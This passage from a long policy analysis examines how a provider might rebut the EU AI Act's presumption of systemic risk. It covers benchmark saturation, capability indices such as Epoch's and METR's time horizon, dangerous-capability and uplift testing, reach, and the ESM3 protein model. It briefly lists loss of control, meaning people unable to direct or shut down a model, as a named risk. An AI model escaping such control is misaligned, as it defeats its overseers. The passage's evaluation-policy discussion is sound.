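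The tests also leave out the agent benchmarks. Removing one benchmark still leaves three made up of short questions or small programming exercises with known answers. Their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they would agree with a test in which the model spends hours repairing software. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent quite precisely from simpler benchmarks and weaker models, which is some reassurance. But those were the agent tests of 2023, and developers have since trained their models specifically for this kind of work. A provider whose model does well on exam questions but poorly as an agent could reasonably argue that the four-benchmark score overstates its capability, and the Commission could argue that the score understates the capability of a model with the reverse profile.

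### Keeping the basket up to date

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend an update every six months. The regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, raise the line as the best models improve, and revise the instructions for running the tests, especially for agents. Any older model that fell below the new line would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities.

This fits the Act's relative definition, but Article 52 gives the provider of an ageing model no clear way to benefit when the line moves up. A provider preparing a rebuttal would also need to know which edition of the basket applied. The natural choice would be the edition in force at notification, since the Commission uses that date for its comparison.

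Six months is not too short an interval. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index of model capabilities, overhauled the index in January 2026 and again in October. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43%. Keeping the questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, although only eight of the 60 were private. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of online workers.

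The JRC basket has aged in the same way. The researchers who compiled it already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro nearly was. In their table, o3-mini scores 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as "Legacy Evaluations", along with MATH-500, whose problems come from the same source as those in MATH-level-5.

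GPQA-diamond would still not count as saturated under the study's test, which requires the three best models to all score within one point of 100%. The top three on Vals AI's leaderboard scored 95.5%, 95.2% and 94.7% in September 2026. If the answer key has a few errors, no model may ever get within one point. Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw this problem and would let the regulator assume a lower maximum, but the regulator would then have to make a judgement instead of applying a clear rule.

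Akhtar and colleagues use a definition that does not require a known maximum. They ask whether the best models are still far enough apart to tell them from one another, and calculate an index:

S = exp(−R²)

Here R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference expected from chance. The closer S is to 1, the more saturated the benchmark. The fifth-best model on Vals AI's leaderboard scores 93.9%. With the authors' default settings, R is about 0.18 and S is about 0.97. They class an S of 0.9 or higher as very high saturation. This looks like the better test for a regulator that wants to know when to retire a benchmark.

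Saturation also narrows the differences in the combined score. A model with 100% on all four benchmarks would get 4.90, and one with 95% on all four would get 4.39. The range between them is about as wide as the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, so very different models could get almost the same score. This already happens on GPQA-diamond, where Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, and Claude Sonnet 5 both have 88.9% on Vals AI's leaderboard.

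An old benchmark can still expose a large gap. GPT-4o's best score on the leaderboard is 53.8%, more than 40 points below the top, which is enough to show that it is no longer among the most advanced models. If our company's model scored 60% on GPQA-diamond in 2027, with similar results on the other three benchmarks, the old basket would support its rebuttal quite well. If the model scored 92%, the company could not use the basket to show that its model was behind, nor could the Commission use it to infer that the model had caught up, because the leaders might be far ahead on tasks that none of these benchmarks contains.

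## Which newer measures of capability could a provider use?

A provider needs a measure that still separates models after older benchmarks have saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best main evidence for a model that is weak in every field, because it covers the most models and shows how far behind a model is, but it can hide strength in a single field. A provider could supplement it with ADeLe, which profiles a model's abilities, and METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete.

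All three assume that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the task. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores of many models, ADeLe rates it on written scales, and METR measures it by how long skilled people take to do the task.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

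expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its index score), D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as models improve. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of about 145. When a model improves from 140 to 150 points, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI separates models near 145 well, but by the same formula a model at 165 should already score about 98%, so it reveals little about today's leaders.

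Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results, and models don't all have to take the same tests. If enough models have taken both an old benchmark and a harder new one, the calculation can place the two benchmarks on the same scale. The index therefore stays useful after any one benchmark saturates, as long as harder ones keep appearing. It used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), received funding from Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models on the index. But Epoch AI controls the index and publishes its code.

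The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

### From points to months

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, scored 129 in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, was 174, or 45 points higher.

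To express this in months, one can look up when the best model of the day first reached Llama's score. That was on 20 June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 29 months before Claude Fable 5.2. The table gives the same calculation for three newer models whose training compute may or may not exceed the threshold:

| Model | Release | Index score (90% interval) | Points behind Claude Fable 5.2 | Months behind |
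|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | 45 | 29 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 31 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | 25 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 17 | 8 |

Dividing the gap by the average rate of progress gives a worse answer. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 45-point gap would equal 39 months of progress. But 39 months before November 2026, the best model scored only about 126. The division doesn't account for the jump in scores when the first reasoning models came out, and Claude Fable 5.2 is above the trend.

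The number of months is also uncertain. Llama would be 26 months behind at the top of its interval and about 44 at the bottom. The scores in the table predate a change of method in November, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The new method allows direct comparisons between models, which is useful for a legal argument (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A provider could cite a 99% probability that the reference model is more capable than its own, which seems to show manifest doubt. But the calculation takes the benchmark results as given, so it doesn't account for tests that failed to bring out what the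 model can do.

The index also changes how some models in the JRC basket compare. Llama fell clearly below GPT-4o on the four benchmarks, but the two are practically tied on Epoch AI's index, with Llama at 129.0 and the three versions of GPT-4o between 128.8 and 129.4. DeepSeek-V3 is still ahead of both, at 133.1. Llama's provider could have used the four benchmarks to make a respectable case for rebutting the presumption, but a broader set of tests would have undermined it.

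The Commission would still have to decide where the most advanced group ends. In the September data, eight models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, were within five points of the leader, and 31 models from eight developers were within ten. A five-point cutoff would let Google, xAI and Meta argue for an exception, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that is supposed to fail only in exceptional cases. A ten-point cutoff seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "the most advanced", though the Act supports no particular number.

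### Is there one kind of capability, or many?

A single index makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found that they do, to some extent. Across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. These correlations are partly due to newer models beating older ones at almost everything. The Commission has to compare models released within a few months of each other, and correlations among those could be considerably lower.

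Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variation, less than the 69% in the JRC study of four benchmarks. The main weights in Epoch's first component are all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like general capability.

The second component is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

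Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. One deep ability may improve performance everywhere, or many separate abilities may rise together because developers pay to improve them all. The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, but Epoch AI still treats the question as open in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

If a single underlying ability explains most benchmark scores, a model that trails by 25 points on 20 benchmarks almost certainly trails on untested tasks too. If models have many separate abilities, a low index score is good evidence only about the fields that the benchmarks cover. A company with a limited budget might have put most of its effort into one field, and an average could hide the model's strength there.

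### ADeLe's ability profiles

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. A language model reads each question and rates how demanding it is on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Some scales concern abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Others concern knowledge, for instance of the natural or social sciences, or features such as how unusual the question is.

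The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model answers 90% of questions at level 2 of quantitative reasoning, 60% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its ability on that scale is about 3.3. The model's profile is its ability on every scale.

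The ratings also showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required specialised knowledge. If a provider submitted a low score on this exam as proof of weak reasoning, the score might only show that its model lacked that knowledge.

Another of the JRC's external studies, JRC143256, uses ADeLe in a framework for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. An ability profile suits that question well, because Article 3(63) requires competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". A regulator could require a minimum level on a minimum number of scales, so that a model would not qualify on a high average that came from only two or three of them.

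The ADeLe paper criticizes principal components because they depend on the particular models and benchmarks in the data. Adding 20 new models and repeating the analysis can change the components, and therefore the score of a model that has not changed. A component also has no meaning until someone interprets its weights and names it. A level on an ADeLe scale refers to a written description, so it should stay the same whichever other models exist.

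This objection is strong if the aim is to explain what a model can do, but weaker for a rebuttal, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. A provider does need a score that does not change while the Commission is deciding. The Epoch index is not perfectly stable, since GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in an early analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by 11 November. ADeLe involves choices too, since researchers chose its 18 scales and a language model assigns the ratings.

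A provider could use ADeLe to show that its model trails the leaders on nearly every scale, which would address the concern that an average score hides a strength. The provider would first need profiles of the current leaders. The 15 models in the paper date from early 2025 or before and include GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 405B, but nothing comparable to Claude Fable 5.2. The question set would probably need an update too. The scales have no fixed maximum, but if the leaders answer nearly all the hardest questions, nobody can tell how far above level 5 they are. The questions are also text with short answers, so they do not test whether a model can work as an agent for hours.

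### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how well agents handle long tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete on half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then attempts each task six times, reviewers check for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time humans need.

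An agent with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the leading models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

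METR added much longer tasks in an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

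Suppose our company's model performs exactly like GPT-5. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 17.5 times as long as GPT-5's, which is 4.1 doublings and puts our model about 15 months behind. On the Epoch index, a model with GPT-5's 150 points is also about 15 months behind the November record. The close match is partly luck, given the uncertainty in both figures. The two measures are not fully independent, since they rose together until METR's older tasks saturated.

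Several things could shift the horizons themselves:

- **Human times.** For the 31 longest tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
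- **Failed attempts.** METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler finds that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.
- **Statistical choices.** In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one mistake in its model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

A provider should rely on the ratio between two models' time horizons, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor does not change it. Even ratios can mislead when the horizons are short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

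Saturation is less of a problem for a provider than for METR, because the provider can show that its model is behind without knowing the leading model's exact horizon. If the provider's model has a reliable horizon of two hours and the leading model's is at least 16 hours, the gap is at least three doublings, or at least 11 months at the current rate.

Getting the measurement is harder. METR keeps some of its tasks private and has limited staff, so it does not promise to test every notable model. When it recalculated its results in January, it covered 14 of 33 models. It left some out because they had been far from the frontier when released, though providers are most likely to need a rebuttal for models of that kind.

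### Choosing between them

| | Epoch index | ADeLe | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | resistant while new, harder benchmarks appear | open-ended scales, but the 2025 questions may be too easy | older tasks saturated in 2026; newer ones are longer |
| Coverage | about 200 models, many fields | 15 models in the 2025 paper, text questions only | selected models, mainly technical work |
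| Cost to the provider | at least four suitable benchmarks | up to 16,000 short questions | about 1,000 agent runs over one to two weeks |
| Transparency | public code and scores, some private questions | published scales, ratings by a language model | public code and data, some private tasks |
| Result | one score, plus three by field | a profile on 18 scales | one length of time |

The Epoch index is the obvious starting point for most providers because it is relatively cheap and the Commission could repeat the calculation. A time horizon would be a valuable addition because it covers long agentic work, which short questions cannot test.

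A model's failures on any of these measures are not evidence for a rebuttal if the leading models fail too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by an AI model useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of employees.

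### Models that are strong in one field

If a model performed like a 150-point model on 12 benchmarks and like a 170-point model on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and all 15 counted equally, its index score would be roughly 154, or 20 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. That average would understate the model's cybersecurity capability. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

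It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with 160 points overall. Moderate differences between a model's overall score and its score in one field are normal, but a difference of 15 or 20 points would not be. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra had 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 in software engineering.

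A time horizon has the opposite weakness. It mostly covers technical work, so a short one shows little about a model's knowledge of biology or its ability to persuade people.

The Act does not specify whether a model has to match the leaders in every field, most fields or just one. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" in the plural and compares general-purpose models, which suggests that a single narrow strength is not enough. But a provider probably could not rely on a low average if its model matched the best in a field as consequential as cybersecurity. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was ten points behind the leader on the index in June.

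A provider should therefore submit its scores by field along with the overall score, even if one of them weakens its case. If the overall gap is large and the model isn't close to the leading models in any field, the capability argument is strong. If the model is close in one field, the provider would have to argue that the Act requires broad capability, and the Commission could accept that argument and still designate the model under Annex XIII.

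## Can evidence of low risk or limited use defeat the presumption?

A provider whose model is as capable as the most advanced models can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Evidence of low risk could support this argument in principle, but few models are likely to qualify. Limited use will hardly ever be enough by itself, because a single user could do enormous harm with a sufficiently dangerous model.

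To qualify, a model would have to be broad enough to count as general-purpose and capable enough to match the leading models, yet unable to cause large-scale harm. A very narrow model, such as one that only plays chess, is not general-purpose, so its provider doesn't need to rebut the presumption.

### What would the provider have to rule out?

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats three parts of the legal definition of systemic risk as "essential characteristics": the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. A provider arguing that its model is low-risk has to show that no risk from the model has all three.

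The Code applies to models already in the systemic-risk class, but it is the best available guide to the risks the Commission will ask about. It names four that every signatory must consider:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
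- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. Reassuring test results on the four named risks would therefore not be enough to make the provider's case.

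The provider might argue that some of these risks are not specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker chatbots also repeat prejudices and invent facts. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for limiting systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. But a provider can rely on the definition while it stands. The Commission could answer that a more capable model makes an old risk much greater, for instance because it is more persuasive.

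The provider also has to rely on a characteristic of the model rather than a safeguard. The Code supports applying this requirement strictly, since the "model" whose risks a signatory assesses includes versions with few or no safeguards. An image generator would still be unable to write software if every filter were removed. A gap in knowledge is less dependable, even if filling it through training would be expensive, because a user may be able to paste the missing research papers into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine.

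### An image generator and an insurance assistant

Suppose a company trains an image generator with 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The model produces drawings, maps and product designs as well as any other model, but its training data contain no photographs of people. It can write only short labels and cannot run code or use tools. Since the European Commission can treat image generators as general-purpose, the company cannot assume that the rules don't apply.

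The company has a strong case on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because the model cannot write laboratory instructions or malicious software, or act on its own. Its case on manipulation is harder to make, because someone could fine-tune the model on photographs and then fake a picture of a politician. The company could reply that people can already do this with weaker models that anyone can download, so the risk is not specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. It could test this by fine-tuning its model and several older ones on the same photographs. If its model's fakes fool viewers no more often than the others', and the company can also rule out risks such as abusive images, the argument should probably succeed.

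The company should also argue that its image generator does not match the most advanced general-purpose models, which can reason and write code as well. But Annex XIII of the Act mentions separate capability thresholds for each type of input and output, so the Commission might compare the model only with other image generators.

Suppose an insurance software company trains a language model with 6×10^25 FLOP that matches the leading models in almost every field. The company removed virology papers from the training data. It sells the model to 40 insurers, whose 9,000 employees use it to process claims. The company argues that the model contains too little knowledge of virology to help anyone start a pandemic, has few users and serves a harmless purpose.

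This argument should fail. The gap in virology does not affect most of the named risks, including cyberattacks. Only the company's contracts limit the model to a harmless purpose. An employee or a thief could use it for something else, and the company could sign up a thousand new customers next year.

### What can tests of dangerous capabilities show?

Some safety tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, while others measure whether it refuses when a user asks it to. Only a test of ability can support a rebuttal, because refusals are safeguards, which do not count toward one.

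Suppose testers ask a model 200 questions about making dangerous pathogens. The released version answers four correctly and refuses the rest. A version without refusal training answers 150 correctly. The 75% score is the relevant one for classification, even though the released version scores only 2%. A poor refusal score doesn't prove ability either, since a model may agree to help and then give useless instructions.

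Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the external studies for the JRC, describes tests for each of the Code's four risks. They differ in what they measure:

| Risk | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | tests of whether models could help develop weapons, including models without safeguards | mainly ability |
| Cyber offence | CyberSecEval, from Meta | attacking ability, but also willingness to misuse tools and resistance to malicious prompts |
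| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, from OpenAI, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to send it money | mainly ability |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | ability to complete long tasks alone, not a tendency to resist control |
| 12 hazards, including CBRN | AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons | mainly refusal |

Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The study cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. Many of them test only something very specific, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. In 2025, many models failed more than 10% of the time on AILuminate. A provider whose model failed only 1% of the time would have good safeguards by comparison on this benchmark, but little evidence for a rebuttal.

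The evidence on cyber offence has since become much more concrete, as GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox. A provider of an equally capable model could hardly cite a low score on an older test to deny a cyber risk.

Proving that an ability is absent also takes a lot of testing. If a model fails all 100 attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for cyberattacks, where each attempt takes little time or money and attackers can often tell at once whether it has worked. In biology, each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

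An uplift study gives more direct evidence. Researchers ask one group to do a task with the model's help and a similar group to do it without. If the groups perform equally well, the model probably adds little to the risk, at least for people with that level of skill. The study should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It should also include experts as well as novices, because a model that is useless to a beginner may still save a trained virologist months of work.

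### The dual-trigger proposal

Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" for classification that combines general capability with harmful tendencies found in safety benchmarks. Testing would take place in two tiers to limit the cost:

1. Every general-purpose model takes an inexpensive set of capability benchmarks, plus efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below a minimum and raises no red flags is generally exempt from further tests.
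2. More capable models take targeted tests for particular risks, such as CBRN and cyber offence. So do weaker models intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure.

The proposal doesn't set pass marks or say whether a model needs both high capability and harmful tendencies to be classified as posing systemic risk, or whether one is enough. If both are needed, a highly capable model could leave the class by doing well on the safety tests, and arguing that a model is low-risk would become a standard procedure. If one is enough, the safety tests can only add models to the class. Vanschoren seems closer to the second position, since the main concern in the study is that capability tests alone will miss dangerous models.

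Requiring both would also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule on mitigations. Safety benchmarks usually test the released model, so a developer could pass them by training the model to refuse. To support a rebuttal, the second tier would have to test a version without safeguards. Testers could do this only with access to that version, which the developer has good reason to guard closely.

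### Does it help to have few users?

Recital 110 of the Act links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the JRC, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote.

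Under the proposal, companies that offer access to a model would report each month how many EU users it has. They would count everyone who sent more than a set number of requests, identifying users by account if registration is required and by IP address if it is not. They would also count customers who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The Commission would add up the figures from all companies.

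A developer may not know how many people use its model. Say it has 400,000 users on its chatbot and 2,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 3 million users. The developer's own records show 402,000 users, but the total is about 3.4 million. To prove that its model's reach is low, the developer would need user figures from its API customers.

Röttger and colleagues reject easier ways to measure how many people use a model. Download counts do not show the number of users, and survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs on. The researchers also leave out individuals who run a model on their own computers, because there are too few of them to matter for a threshold that would probably be in the millions.

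That omission is reasonable for the risks the study addresses, which come mainly from bias. A model with a slight political or cultural bias may gradually shift public opinion if millions of people use it, even if it is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think these risks are less severe than those from frontier capabilities but are almost certainly already occurring. But private copies may matter most for deliberate misuse, because the developer cannot monitor or block them.

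Under the legal definition in Article 3(65), a model can have a significant impact because of its reach "or" because of negative effects on, for example, public health or security. Evidence of low reach addresses only the first possibility. The Code likewise lists dependence on reach as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risk, not an essential one. Another contributing characteristic is that a few people can cause disproportionate harm.

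Hacker and colleagues are more sympathetic to providers with few users. They warn that the compute threshold may misclassify models that took a lot of compute to train but have "limited societal integration". They note that systemic risk in finance depends on how institutions interact rather than on the properties of any one institution. By that standard, a model that hardly anyone relies on poses little systemic risk. But their criteria for systemic risk also include the scale of the damage and whether it is irreversible, and a pandemic that one user started would meet both.

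Timing is another obstacle, because most models have no users when their providers notify the Commission. A provider could therefore offer only a sales forecast. If the provider plans to publish the model's parameters, even a good forecast is of little use, because it cannot limit, count or take back the copies.

Low reach might still help rebut the presumption when the only remaining risks depend on wide use. If the image generator's main fault is that it draws most doctors as men, it is unlikely to change society's view of doctors with only a few thousand users. The Commission could then grant an exception on the condition that the model's use stays limited.

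### How the Annex XIII criteria can work against a provider

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designating a model. A provider can use the same criteria to support a rebuttal, but each can also count against it:

| Criterion | Could help the provider | Could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | a small model | a very large one |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | little data, or poor data | excellent data that make a small model strong |
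| (c) Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | just above 10^25 FLOP | many times the threshold |
| (d) Types of input and output | images only | leading performance in one type, or use of biological sequences |
| (e) Capability tests, including adaptability, autonomy and tools | low scores in every field | long tasks completed without help |
| (f) Impact on the internal market due to reach | few business users | at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
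| (g) Registered end-users | few | millions |

Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for "an overall assessment" of these criteria, so a provider cannot avoid designation just by doing well on one or two. But a single criterion may weigh heavily against a provider. The European Commission writes in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". If a provider advertises its model as an independent worker, the Commission may cite the advertisement as evidence of its autonomy.

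Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market if it "has been made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users, a figure that also appears in the Digital Markets Act. This is not yet a presumption of systemic risk. Because the count is based on availability, it may include customers who rarely use the model. The Annex contains no presumption that a model with 9,000 business users lacks a high impact.

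A successful rebuttal does not protect a provider from these criteria. The company from earlier sections, whose model took 1.8×10^25 FLOP to train, might win an exception in July 2027 because its model trails the leaders, and then have 12,000 business customers by December. The Commission could then presume a high market impact and consider designation. The company would reply that systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Commission has agreed its model lacks. No court has settled whether this argument is right. Article 3(65) supports it, but Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities, and recital 111 treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

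The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 independent experts, whose work includes model classification. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model.

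### Should the Commission designate ESM3?

A narrow range of outputs does not guarantee low risk, as the debate over ESM3 illustrates. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should designate it anyway.

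They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can together make an attack much more likely. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of the steps to 70% almost quadruples this, to 3%. But if one of the other three steps has only a 1% chance of success, the same improvements raise the overall chance from about 0.016% to 0.06%. The relative increase is the same, but the attack remains very unlikely.

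These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured ESM3's effect on the steps. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and rest on the model's documentation. They also report the more sceptical view of Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), that current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk.

Qureshi and colleagues also seem to confuse two versions of ESM3. They attribute 1.07×10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the 6 × P × D rule gives only 6.5×10^21 FLOP for their figure of 771 billion training tokens. The developer would have had to go through the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) much more plausibly gives 10^24 FLOP for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.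 The difference matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while the largest is available only through an online service with safety filters. The version that is easiest to misuse was probably trained with well below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

Designation also faces a legal obstacle, since only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk. Under the Guidelines, a model usually has to generate language, images or video to count as general-purpose. Hopkins suggests that protein sequences could count as a language, or that the Commission could use its exception for models that miss this criterion but are unusually general. Qureshi and colleagues doubt that "language" in the Guidelines includes proteins. They find more support for classifying protein models as general-purpose in recital 98, under which models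 with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the drafters had biological risks in mind, but the Annex only helps to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

The concern about ESM3 is reasonable, but the case for designating it now is weak. The Commission would have to stretch its own definition of a general-purpose model and then defend the decision with risk ratings that no experiment supports. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer that the Commission also revise the Guidelines, which would at least give developers a general rule. They also discuss amending the Act so that a dangerous model need not be general-purpose, or using export controls and the proposed EU Biotech Act. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thinks that such tools may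 pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a distinct policy response. Separate rules may suit these models better, because a biotechnology law could restrict access to a dangerous protein model without proof that it can do a wide range of other things.

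## Can a provider show what a model will be able to do before it is trained?

A provider can forecast an untrained model's benchmark scores, but in recent tests the typical error ranged from about 2 percentage points to more than 20, depending on the method and the benchmark. A forecast can therefore support an exception for a model that will clearly trail the leaders, at least until real scores are available, but it is too imprecise to decide close cases.

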